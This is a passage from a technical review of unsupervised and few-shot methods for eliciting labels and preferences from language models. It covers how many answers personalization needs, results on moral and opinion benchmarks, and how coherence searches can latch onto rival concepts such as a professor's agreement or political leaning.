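| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 17 | 43 |
| 0 | never enough | never enough | never enough |

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FSPO* that N answers to two-way questions can distinguish at most 2ᴺ different people. Picking out one taste from a million equally likely ones therefore takes at least 20 answers, even if the person is perfectly consistent and every question halves the remaining candidates.

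Realistic descriptions of taste allow for far more than a million possibilities. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes people on 90 dimensions, with a positive, negative or neutral preference on each. If all 3⁹⁰ combinations were equally likely, identifying one of them would take at least 143 yes-or-no answers. A method that works with ten answers must therefore either assume that most combinations are rare or recover only the preferences on the main dimensions.

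The guarantee in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* requires far more labels than the two-concept example. Lowering a concept's weight from one in a hundred to one in a million reduces coherence by about 13.3 bits. At 400 labels per bit, the rate for 90% accuracy, the guarantee then requires about 5,300 more labels, while the example needs three more answers. The gap arises because the guarantee has to hold for every possible labelling, even if the model's weights are badly wrong, whereas the example assumes that one of two known concepts is right. The number for a real person is probably somewhere in between.

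Choosing questions well also reduces how many are needed. In the two-concept example, about half of random questions would be wasted on pairs where the same poem is better under both concepts. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses the comparison whose result is most uncertain, given the person's earlier answers. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

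A person's answers could replace some of the random labels ICM starts with. In the two-concept example, the person would then need to give three informative answers rather than two, because the search can change labels it revisits. The methods researchers have tested for learning individual preferences don't use ICM, but their results show how much can be learned from a few answers.

### What a few answers achieve

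Studies of these methods report two measures, accuracy and win rate. Accuracy is how often a method correctly predicts which of two given responses a person prefers. Win rate is how often the person, or a model standing in for them, prefers the method's own response to one from a baseline. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance, and a win rate of 50% means the method did no better than the baseline.

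The most sobering results come from real users. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models, and from PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many countries. They often had only 5 to 15 comparisons per person to learn from. Their method, SynthesizeMe, works in three steps:

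1. A language model guesses why the person made some of the earlier choices. The method keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same person.
2. From these explanations, the model writes a persona.
3. The method selects the past comparisons that are most useful as examples and puts them in the prompt along with the persona.

With Llama 3.3 70B, this raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. Each additional comparison added about 0.8 percentage points on Chatbot Arena. The gains are modest, given margins of error of about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and just over 1 point on PRISM.

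Ryan and colleagues got better results from a reward model that had no personal information and was fine-tuned on the pooled choices of many users. It reached 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas changed these figures by less than a point, well within the margin of error. They had kept only comparisons on which five AI judges tended to disagree, but even there, many people's choices were more useful than a few of the person's own. Most of what the models could predict in these datasets was apparently not specific to individual users.

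The method of Shenfeld and colleagues, PReF, reduces the number of answers by assuming that people's tastes are combinations of a few shared ones. It gives a response *y* to a prompt *x* the score

r(x, y) = λ₁ φ₁(x, y) + λ₂ φ₂(x, y) + …

PReF learns the functions φ from many people's choices and uses the same ones for everyone. These functions may correspond to qualities such as formality or brevity. Only the weights λ differ from person to person, so a new user has to answer just enough questions to estimate a few weights. On PRISM, using more than about six functions brought little improvement.

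Shenfeld and colleagues first tested PReF on 84 users simulated by a language model, each with two traits from a list of seven opposing pairs, such as preferring long or short responses. PReF scored 77% after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. The paper describes these figures as win rates in one place and as a measure of how well PReF predicts choices in another. Seven perfectly consistent answers could in principle distinguish 84 users, so it makes sense that most of the improvement came early. A reward model trained from scratch for each user needed about 25 times as much data.

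They then recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF learned from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, the volunteers chose between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a version adapted to their taste, and preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is good evidence that the volunteers liked the adapted responses better, but weaker evidence that PReF had learned what was distinctive about each volunteer, because the adapted responses were compared with standard ones rather than with responses adapted to somebody else.

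Singh and colleagues instead train a model on many simulated users to infer a user's taste from a few choices in the prompt, a method they call few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO). In one test the model wrote reviews of films, books and series for users who differed in how positive and how concise they liked reviews to be. With eight choices per user, FSPO won against the untrained model 80% of the time for the types of user it had trained on and 74% for combinations of those types. Putting the eight choices in the untrained model's prompt gave win rates of 69% and 59%.

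In a larger test with 1,500 simulated users, FSPO had a win rate of 82.6% against the untrained model. A model trained on everyone's pooled choices, with no information about the individual, had a win rate of 72.4%, so more than two-thirds of the improvement over 50% was available without learning anything about the user. In a study with 50 real people, FSPO won 68% of the time against the untrained model. That study did not include the model trained on pooled choices, so how much of the gain came from knowing the person is unknown.

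Simulated users are also easier to learn from. Singh and colleagues noticed that their personas often left the choice between two responses open, so they added details until the choice was clearer. This lowered the choice's average entropy, a measure of unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. A two-way choice comes out the same way about 66% of the time at the first entropy and 97% at the second. In the two-concept example, this change would reduce the number of answers needed from dozens to a few.

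Li and colleagues built the "users" in their study from responses that people had posted on Reddit. They had language models rate the responses on the 90 dimensions, then grouped those that expressed similar preferences. Each user is therefore a collection of real texts, but no actual person made the choices. The researchers' model, AlignXpert, predicted these users' preferences with about 54% accuracy from two earlier examples and 59% from sixteen. Mistral 7B, an ordinary chat model given the same examples in its prompt, stayed at about 50% throughout.

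| Method | Users | Answers or examples per user | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe | real, Chatbot Arena | often 5–15 | 62.0% accuracy | 56.7% for the same model without personal information |
| SynthesizeMe | real, PRISM | often 5–15 | 57.0% accuracy | 54.4% for the same model without personal information |
| PReF | 28 real volunteers | 15 | 67% win rate | ordinary GPT-4o responses |
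| FSPO | simulated, reviews | 8 | 74–80% win rate | 59–69% for the same choices in an untrained model's prompt |
| FSPO | 50 real people | a few | 68% win rate | untrained model's responses |
| AlignXpert | assembled from Reddit posts | 16 | 59% accuracy | about 50% for Mistral 7B |

### Describing a preference instead of demonstrating it

A person could also say what they want. "I like poems about the sun" would be enough in the poem test. For Singh and colleagues' 1,500 simulated users, putting the user's full description in the prompt gave a win rate of 90.9%, compared with 82.6% for FSPO with a few of the user's choices. FSPO reached 90.3% when it first used those choices to write its own description of the user.

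Those descriptions were unusually good, however, because a model had generated the users' choices from them. Real people leave things out and may not be aware of all their preferences. The participants in PRISM had written instructions for how a chatbot should respond. When Shenfeld and colleagues used these instructions as prompts, the responses had a win rate of 61.9%, compared with 76.7% for PReF after 5 answers and 80.2% after 10. Language models simulated the participants in this test, so the results are better evidence that the written instructions were incomplete than of how satisfied the participants would have been.

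Li and colleagues report the highest accuracy for written profiles, 91.4%, but this figure is misleading. A language model wrote each profile by comparing the two responses in the test question, knowing which one was supposed to be preferred, so the profile contained much of the answer. The model that scored 91.4% with these profiles reached about 60% when given examples of the user's earlier behaviour instead.

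People's own descriptions can still be useful if a model has learned to follow them. Balepur and colleagues trained a small Llama model on personas that a larger one had inferred from existing preference data. Eight students then wrote 144 personas for questions they might ask a chatbot, and rated the small model's responses. On one of two sets of questions, they found these responses clearly better adapted to their personas than those of a model trained on the same data without personas, but the improvement was small on the other set.

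A model may not use a person's preferences even when they are in the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this by reversing users' preferences, both in the examples given to the model and in the correct answers. A model that followed the preferences perfectly would therefore reverse all its choices. Three ordinary chat models reversed between 3% and 15% of their choices. AlignXpert, which was trained on about 92,000 examples of personal preferences, reversed between 37% and 61%, depending on the version and the dataset.

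## Group values and questions without an agreed answer

A model can learn a group's values more easily than one person's, because the group's members and opponents have usually written a lot about those values. Researchers can also check the model's labels against surveys. But on a moral or political question, a golden label may record either a fact or only the view of most annotators, so high accuracy may show only that the model agrees with that majority.

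### What a correct label can mean

A dataset may lack reliable labels for four different reasons:

| Situation | Example | What a correct label would record | What disagreement among annotators means |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer exists but is hard to find | Does this long program have a security flaw? | The fact | Some annotators are wrong |
| The answer depends on whose view one asks for | Would most people in Japan call this rude? | What that group's members say | Annotators may belong to different groups or misjudge the group |
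| People disagree and no view is privileged | Which of two patients should get a kidney? | No single answer, at best how opinion divides | The question is contested |
| The question is too vague | Was it wrong to break into the building? | Nothing, until someone adds the missing facts | Annotators filled the gaps differently |

Small changes can move a question from one row to another. Adding "according to most people in Japan" gives a contested question an answer that a survey can establish. Adding facts to a vague question can settle it or reveal a real disagreement.

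Datasets often hide these differences. Many moral datasets draw on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Members can blame the poster, the other side, everyone or no one, or say they need more information. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) kept only the verdicts that blamed or cleared the poster, which made up 98.6% of the total.

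ICM also works with only two labels, and its score favours labels that all follow one outlook. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of people will give the liberal answer to every question in a political survey and the other 40% will give the conservative answer to every question. The liberal labelling then has a coherence of log₂ 0.6, or −0.74 bits, and the conservative one −1.32 bits. Both have a mutual predictability of zero, the maximum, because any one label reveals all the others. A search would settle on one side, possibly the smaller one, and the labels would not show that the other side existed.

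### ICM on moral judgements

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested whether ICM can label moral judgements. They used four base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B.

The first test used 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. The model had to label claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" true or false. Without examples, the smaller Llama model did only slightly better than chance and the larger one scored about 75%. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models, better than chat models achieved even with many labelled examples in the prompt. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human ones.

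The second test used ETHICS, a benchmark based on several traditions in moral philosophy. The table shows accuracy (in per cent) before and after ICM wherever Alizadeh and colleagues report it in their text.

| Part of ETHICS | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense: was the action clearly wrong? | 65 → 86 | – | 67 → 96 |
| Deontology and justice: is the excuse or justification reasonable? | about 58 → 80 | under 80 → 94 | – |
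| Utilitarianism: which situation is more pleasant? | 52 → 60 | 76 → 82 | 49 → 60 |

The third test combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 claims about equal rights, such as "women have the right to equal pay". Any answer that denied a group a right counted as an error. Base models made errors on 11.97% of claims on average and chat models on 9.85%, while ICM's labels were wrong on 4.1%, or about 330 claims. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

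Alizadeh and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model. They labelled 4,000 claims from Norm Bank with ICM, trained a first reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 claims, and trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model's accuracy was 71.3–75.4%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained with the final model's scores won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with scores from the human-labelled reward model.

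### What the moral benchmarks leave out

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have considerable moral reasoning ability that ICM can bring out. How widely this conclusion applies depends on how people made the benchmarks.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) deliberately removed disagreement from the ETHICS dataset, which they introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Several workers relabelled each example, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. For the longer commonsense stories, they used only Reddit posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain, although annotators in India still matched 93.9% of the commonsense labels.

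A high score on ETHICS therefore shows that a model can identify norms that nearly everyone in these countries shares. These are the easiest moral concepts for ICM to find, because so much of the training text assumes them. The score is little evidence of how ICM would label the questions that Hendrycks and colleagues left out.

The labels in the utilitarian part record common tastes rather than judgements about the greatest good, because workers ranked pairs of situations by how pleasant they would be for a typical American. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores on this part to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but their prompt may also have contributed. They ask which statement is "more useful" and then have the model judge whether one is "more pleasant". In their example, a little brother giggles during hide-and-seek in one statement and gets tired enough to nap without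 whining in the other. The giggling is arguably more pleasant and the nap more useful, so a search could label such pairs consistently by either standard.

Norm Bank's yes-or-no claims are also simpler than they look. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced the collection, which pairs rules of thumb written by people with reversed versions produced by largely automatic methods. For example, "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" became "It is rude to protect the feelings of others". Much of the task is therefore noticing a swapped moral word. GPT-3, a model from 2020, scored 82.2% on these claims with 30 labelled examples in its prompt, about the same as the lowest ICM result. Logical consistency probably contributed little to that ICM result, because a random sample of 2,024 from nearly 480,000 claims would contain only about four complete pairs of opposites.

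The labels also reflect particular people's morality. Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of crowdworkers' judgements and do not endorse any of them as correct. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave standard morality questionnaires to Delphi, a model trained on Norm Bank. Delphi put most weight on personal autonomy, care and fairness, and least on loyalty to one's group. It agreed with every statement about valuing all people's welfare equally and with none that justified harming someone for a greater good. These results are roughly what one would expect from the annotators, who were probably younger, more educated and more liberal than the US population, like other American crowdworkers.

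ICM did not learn from these labels, so its agreement with them must come from the base model's training text. Perhaps most people share these norms, or perhaps the people who write most online resemble the annotators. Norm Bank alone can't separate the two explanations.

The equal-rights test has a different problem, because some of its claims describe violations, such as people being arbitrarily arrested or punished for something they haven't done. A model that labels "homeless people are arbitrarily arrested" as true counts as biased, although it may be describing an unjust world. All the models made fewer errors when the statements said what *should* be the case, which fits this explanation. The test also suits ICM unusually well. Labelling every right true and every violation false, whoever the people are, gives a perfect score, and this uniform rule also makes the labels very easy to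 predict from one another.

People rarely disagree about these statements in the abstract. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) explains that disputes arise when rights conflict, such as free expression with privacy, or free movement with public health. A low error rate on the equal-rights claims does not show which right a model would put first when two conflict.

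### How models handle real disagreement

Russo and colleagues tested chat models on the kind of dilemma that ETHICS excludes. They collected 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts on them from the Reddit forum, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts so that models would be less likely to recognise them from training. They then asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the people's share.

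The models came close to the human verdicts on dilemmas where at least 90% of people agreed. Where opinion was almost evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 0.34 on average. If exactly half of the people find an action acceptable, a model with this error gives the same verdict about 84% of the time. Combining the answers of several models reduced the error only to about 0.30. The models usually favoured "acceptable".

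The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, accounted for 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found a similar pattern in choices between patients. Models often agreed with the majority in clear cases, but tended to give one firm recommendation where people were divided.

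None of these experiments used ICM. ICM's labels would probably reflect disagreement even less, because it gives each example only one label, while a chat model's answers can vary when the question is repeated.

A model may give the same verdict as most people for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 items from ETHICS and asked people and models for a judgement and, on many items, the moral principles behind it. Three leading chat models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI matched the majority of human annotators on 88–89% of items. For actions judged wrong, the researchers measured the overlap between two sets of principles by dividing the number of principles they shared by the number of distinct principles across both sets. The overlap averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69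 between two of the leading models.

People differed a good deal in their reasons, so the gap between people and models is modest. The models' similarity to one another is more striking. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons a model states may not be the ones that produced its answer. But if the stated reasons do influence the answer, a model could agree with people on a benchmark and disagree with them on cases where, for example, honesty conflicts with avoiding harm. Checking the benchmark labels alone would not reveal this, because people's reasons and the model's lead to the same labels there.

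### Asking for a named group's view

A contested question becomes answerable if the prompt specifies whose view to report. In 2026, researchers tried this with a version of ICM conditioned on a persona, which is a group such as Republicans or people from Brazil. For example, they had the model judge the claim that the majority of people from Brazil would answer "Should" when asked whether women should have equal rights with men, rather than answer that question itself. The golden labels come from surveys.

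They used four datasets:

- GlobalOpinionQA, with 180 survey questions and answers from 13 countries;
- OpinionQA, with American survey answers divided into Democrats, Republicans and Independents;
- Persona-Tailoring, with pairs of responses for four types of user, based on the personas that Balepur and colleagues had collected;
- OvertonBench, with open-ended questions, on which a score from 0 to 5 measures how well a response represents a group's view.

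For each group, a base model labelled the claims with ICM. The researchers then put these labelled claims into the prompt of a chat model and tested it on other questions about the same group. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average results on GlobalOpinionQA were:

| Labelled examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Examples as accurate as ICM's but less coherent | 67.0 |
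| ICM's labels | 71.7 |
| Golden labels | 70.9 |

ICM's small lead over golden labels means little, since its accuracy varied from 66% to 79% across the four parts of the dataset. A related George Washington University thesis, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (Pei, 2026), reports equally close results on two other datasets. ICM scored 81.9% against 81.0% for golden labels on OpinionQA, and 77.4% against 78.0% on Persona-Tailoring. On OvertonBench, ICM's labels raised the score for Republicans from 2.80 to 3.88, while the score for Democrats was already 4.75 without examples and hardly changed.

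ICM's labels did this well although many were wrong. On GlobalOpinionQA, their accuracy ranged from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. The researchers conclude that coherence can matter more than the accuracy of individual labels. This is supported by the fact that ICM's examples did better than equally accurate but less coherent ones in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Seeing the format of the task can't explain the difference, since both kinds of example show the format. Wen and colleagues had found the same when they fine-tuned models on randomly corrupted labels.

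Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Without examples, the base model rarely called two opposite answers on GlobalOpinionQA both true or both false, but its accuracy was low.

### Why naming the group helps

A labelling method cannot recover one person's preferences if none of its inputs depend on them. Naming a group in the prompt removes this obstacle for group values. The prompts for Democrats and Republicans then differ, so their labels can differ too. People need to supply only the group's name, because the model was trained on text by and about both groups and can connect each name with that group's views.

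The group's name is of little use if the training text contains few of the group's views or mostly describes the group from outside. The researchers studied this with Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, the three countries for which ICM had performed worst. They found the question whose label ICM was least certain about, replaced that label with the correct survey answer, and ran the search again with the answer fixed. They did this once for each of the four parts of the dataset, so each country needed only four human answers. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of two other ways of choosing the questions.

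| Country | Question ICM was least certain about | Question the prompted model was least certain about | Random question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |

For Nigeria, the four answers raised accuracy by 33 percentage points. Such a large gain makes sense if the search had been choosing between two overall pictures of Nigerian opinion. One answer could then change many other labels, but only if the two pictures differed on that question.

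The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because every search used the same random seed and ICM's result depends partly on its random start. The researchers also needed the golden labels to know which countries ICM had handled worst. They found no significant changes for the other countries. Britain was among the three even though British writing is plentiful online, which suggests that a lack of training text is not the only cause of poor results.

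### What a group's name leaves out

For all three countries, the human answers made the labels less coherent but raised accuracy on other questions. For Britain and Nigeria, the labels also became more accurate. There, the search had preferred labels that fitted together better but were wrong more often, as one would expect if the model relied on stereotypes. If most of what a model has read about a country comes from foreigners who consider its people traditional, it may predict traditional answers about family, religion and work alike. Each answer would make the others more probable, so no contradiction would reveal the mistake. The paper on persona-conditioned ICM warns that training text may misrepresent regions with little internet access, including what most people there think.

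A claim about the majority also hides differences within the group. "Most people from Brazil would say yes" is true whether 51% or 99% say yes, and a model that labels it correctly gets the same score either way. Few members of a group may hold the majority view on every question. If 60% hold it on each of ten unrelated questions, only about 0.6% hold it on all ten. Real opinions are related, so the true share would be higher, but it may still be small. The researchers also excluded questions with five-point scales, which would have shown how strongly people felt.

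Adding demographic details to the prompt does not restore this variety. Russo and colleagues told models to answer as forum members, with ages and genders chosen to match the forum's users. The resulting distribution of verdicts was slightly less like the human distribution than the one from GPT models given no such descriptions. Sorensen points out in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025) that values vary within groups and even within a single person.

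Someone also has to choose the group. A hospital could ask how most doctors, patients or taxpayers would allocate a kidney, and each question would have a well-defined answer. Choosing which answer should count reopens the original disagreement, and predicting each group's view more accurately would not settle it.

### Confidence where there is no answer

A labelling method would be safer on contested questions if it at least gave them low confidence. Canavan and colleagues tested for this by mixing solutions to GSM8K maths problems with political value claims, which they had GPT-4o mini rewrite so that none could be objectively right or wrong. One claim is that society should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty.

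Each method gave every item a truth score. With prompting, for example, this was the difference between the log-probabilities of a positive and a negative answer. Ideally, correct maths solutions would get very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

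where G stands for the maths scores, P for the political scores, Var for the variance and μ for the average. The result is close to 100% if all political claims get about the average maths score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

They tested bootstrapped prompts, CCS and other probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Some methods used no labels, and others used labels only from an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. Every method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two averages are equal, the political scores were at least 82% as spread out as the maths scores, which means the methods scored contested claims about as confidently as maths.

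Relative confidence can also be low because the two averages differ. If every political claim got the same score, two standard deviations away from the maths average, relative confidence would be only 33%, even though the method favoured no political claim over another. CCS had a similar problem, as it largely separated the political claims from the maths solutions. Bootstrapped prompting is the clearer case of overconfidence, because it distinguished correct from incorrect maths solutions well but gave political claims similarly extreme scores.

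This result matters for ICM, although Canavan and colleagues ran bootstrapping instead, which takes less compute, because both methods fill the prompt with examples labelled true or false. Any contested claims also get one of these labels, so the model sees no example of a claim without a definite answer.

A probe trained on correct labels did much better. Canavan and colleagues gave it a target of 0.5 for every political claim, and it learned to score these claims between the correct and incorrect maths solutions. The model's internal states therefore contain enough information to tell political claims from maths solutions. But the two look so different that the probe may have detected the subject rather than the lack of an agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic.

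A harder test uses disputed and undisputed questions on the same subject. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this in 2020 with about 1,000 stories that had divided Reddit users. They checked whether models were less certain about these than about clear-cut ones, using a measure on which guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. The three models they tested scored between 56% and 69%. Those models are now very old, but *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports a related weakness in newer ones. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made models express indecision more often but did not fully teach them when people would be undecided.

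Adding a third label, "no agreed answer", would not by itself solve the problem for ICM. Giving every example this label would be as trivial a solution as labelling everything "True". Preventing this would require a rule or some examples from people showing which questions do have an agreed answer.

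## When a more prominent concept replaces the intended one

Even highly accurate labels are useless if they answer a different question from the one people asked. This can happen whenever a dataset contains a rival concept, meaning a concept other than the intended one that also yields consistent, predictable labels. If the rival is more salient to the model, a search for consistent labels may select it instead. Researchers first showed this for CCS, a method that looks for truth in a model's hidden states.

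### Why CCS accepts any yes-or-no feature

Burns and colleagues designed CCS on the assumption that few features in a language model other than truth would meet its consistency requirements. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet them.

The proof is short. Take an arbitrary feature, such as whether a question contains an odd number of letters, and define a probe as follows:

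1. If the question has the feature, the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" statement and 0 for the "No" statement.
2. If it doesn't, the probe outputs 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No".

"Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe outputs p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. The first CCS penalty is then [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0, and the second is min(0, 1)² = 0. Both penalties are at their minimum, although the probe has classified cats as non-mammals by counting letters. The same holds for every other question and every other feature. For 1,000 questions, CCS gives a perfect score to all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings.

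A second theorem covers real probes, which output values between 0 and 1. Farquhar and colleagues start with any trained probe and any set of labels. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen label, they replace both of its outputs with 1 minus their value, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum of the two outputs still differs from 1 by 0.1, and each output is as far from 0.5 as before, so the penalties don't change. For this proof, they had to correct the second penalty, which originally rewarded outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1.

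The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A CCS probe only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, so it may be unable to express a letter count, for example. Which feature it finds depends on the model, the prompt and the details of training. The penalties don't require that feature to be truth, so experiments are needed to see which features CCS finds in practice.

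### Inserted words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews, which the probes were supposed to sort into positive or negative. They used Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the other half.

Without "Banana" or "Shed" added to the prompts, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. With the words added, accuracy fell to 50%. Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, which ignore logical consistency, mostly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. CCS results depended on the random start, and many of the 50 probes separated the two words perfectly.

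Real datasets rarely contain anything so odd, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies, and included her opinion of whether the review was positive or negative, which was chosen at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review, and CCS did this much more uniformly across random starts. One mention of the opinion was enough to produce this result with Chinchilla, but a model trained to follow instructions required a prompt that repeated the opinion several times.

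In both experiments, a probe trained on correct labels still worked well. The model therefore represented the sentiment of the reviews, but the unsupervised methods found something else.

A subtler version never stated Alice's opinion on the text in question. The task was to identify a text's topic. In the solved examples, Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate in this version, as did every method on the model trained to follow instructions.

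Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. When the prompt states Alice's opinion, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether her word matches the proposed answer. The labels would be wrong for the task under either explanation.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA made the same predictions more often than their accuracies alone would explain. PCA doesn't use consistency, so the consistency penalty in CCS probably had little effect, and both methods were picking up whatever stood out most in the hidden states. They expected later methods to avoid traps as crude as "Banana" and "Shed", but still to have trouble telling the truth from other people's beliefs. To predict text well, a model has to work out what the writer believes, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

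### Whether mutual predictability solves the problem

Wen and colleagues answer this criticism with mutual predictability, which rules out most of the labellings in the theorem. If labels depended on letter counts, a model would probably give each one a probability of about 0.5, even with all the others in the prompt. The total log probability for 1,000 examples would then be 1,000 × log 0.5, or about −693, compared with about −51 if each label had a probability of 0.95.

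It does not rule out labels that match Alice's opinion. A model needs only a few examples to infer the pattern, and can then predict the rest almost perfectly. Such labels may even score higher than the correct ones. Suppose a task is so hard that the model gives each correct label a probability of only 0.7 when it sees the others. The correct labels then score −357 for 1,000 examples, while labels that match Alice's opinion score −51 if the model gives each a probability of 0.95. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. The harder the task, the less predictable the correct labels are, and the larger the advantage of labels that are easier to predict. ICM is meant for tasks that people find hard to judge, and many of those will be hard for the model too.

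The evidence here is indirect, because Wen and colleagues did not test ICM on prompts with an added opinion. Some of it comes from Fabien Roger's probe version of mutual predictability, which did about as well as CCS. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that this is unsurprising because both methods look for a boundary with as few examples near it as possible. If they are right, mutual predictability adds little to CCS when applied to hidden states, and gives no special protection against a more prominent concept.

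In a comment on Wen and colleagues' blog post, a reader described an informal experiment that used ICM's approach to label a set of everyday moral dilemmas and regularly asked the model to explain its labels. By about the middle of the run, the explanations had settled on a contrast between restraint and self-care on one side and assertiveness and duty on the other. The reader compared this to PCA, because the search seemed to have found a major way in which the dilemmas differed. This is a single anecdote, and the model's explanations may not describe how it really chose the labels. But the result is what one would expect from a search that does not specify which concept to use.

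### Professors, politics and offensive comments

The most systematic evidence comes from Canavan and colleagues, who in February 2026 tested bootstrapped prompting and several kinds of probe on datasets with rival concepts. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model throughout and did not run ICM itself.

The first test used pairs of solutions to GSM8K maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, and the task was to identify which was more correct. One solution in each pair, chosen at random, also had an extra feature. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In another, the solution had unusual punctuation, such as exclamation marks instead of full stops. In the third, it was written in the past or future tense rather than the present.

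The other two tests used competing concepts already present in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, with labels for features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness.

| Dataset | What the prompt asked | Rival concept | Result |
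|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Which solution is more correct? | A professor agrees | Most methods lost over 10 percentage points |
| GSM8K | Which solution is more correct? | Unusual punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| GSM8K | Which solution is more correct? | Changed tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| LIAR | Is the statement factually correct? | Political leaning | All methods except combinations of PCA probes followed political leaning more closely |
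| Civil Comments | Is the comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity | All methods except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well or better |

Since the professor backed the right and wrong solutions equally often, a method that always followed the professor would have scored 50%. A fall from 80% to 70%, for example, would mean that about a third of the labels were based on the professor's view. That view had therefore replaced correctness for some of the labels, but probably not all.

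Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor had the largest effect because agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, so their evidence for the explanation is the same drop it is meant to explain. Professors are also usually right about school maths, which is a reason to rely on them that doesn't apply to exclamation marks.

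The results on LIAR and Civil Comments are more worrying, because nobody had planted the competing concept and the prompt named the intended one. When the prompt named political leaning or toxicity instead, the methods labelled the texts by that concept. This one-way failure is what one would expect if one concept in each pair was much more salient. On LIAR, two other factors may have contributed: the prompt about factual correctness still described each text as a "political statement", and a model of this size may lack the knowledge to judge whether many of the claims are true.

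How far this applies to ICM depends on how similar ICM is to bootstrapping. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the later experiments and the theory all give some reason to expect the two methods to produce similar labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* analyses a simple form of bootstrapping, in which a model labels examples one after another and keeps each label in its prompt. This amounts to sampling a whole labelling with roughly the probability the model gives it. A concept with a weight of 99% would then determine the labels about 99 times out of 100. ICM instead searches for labels that maximise a score closely related to that probability, and labels based on a less salient concept can score equally well.

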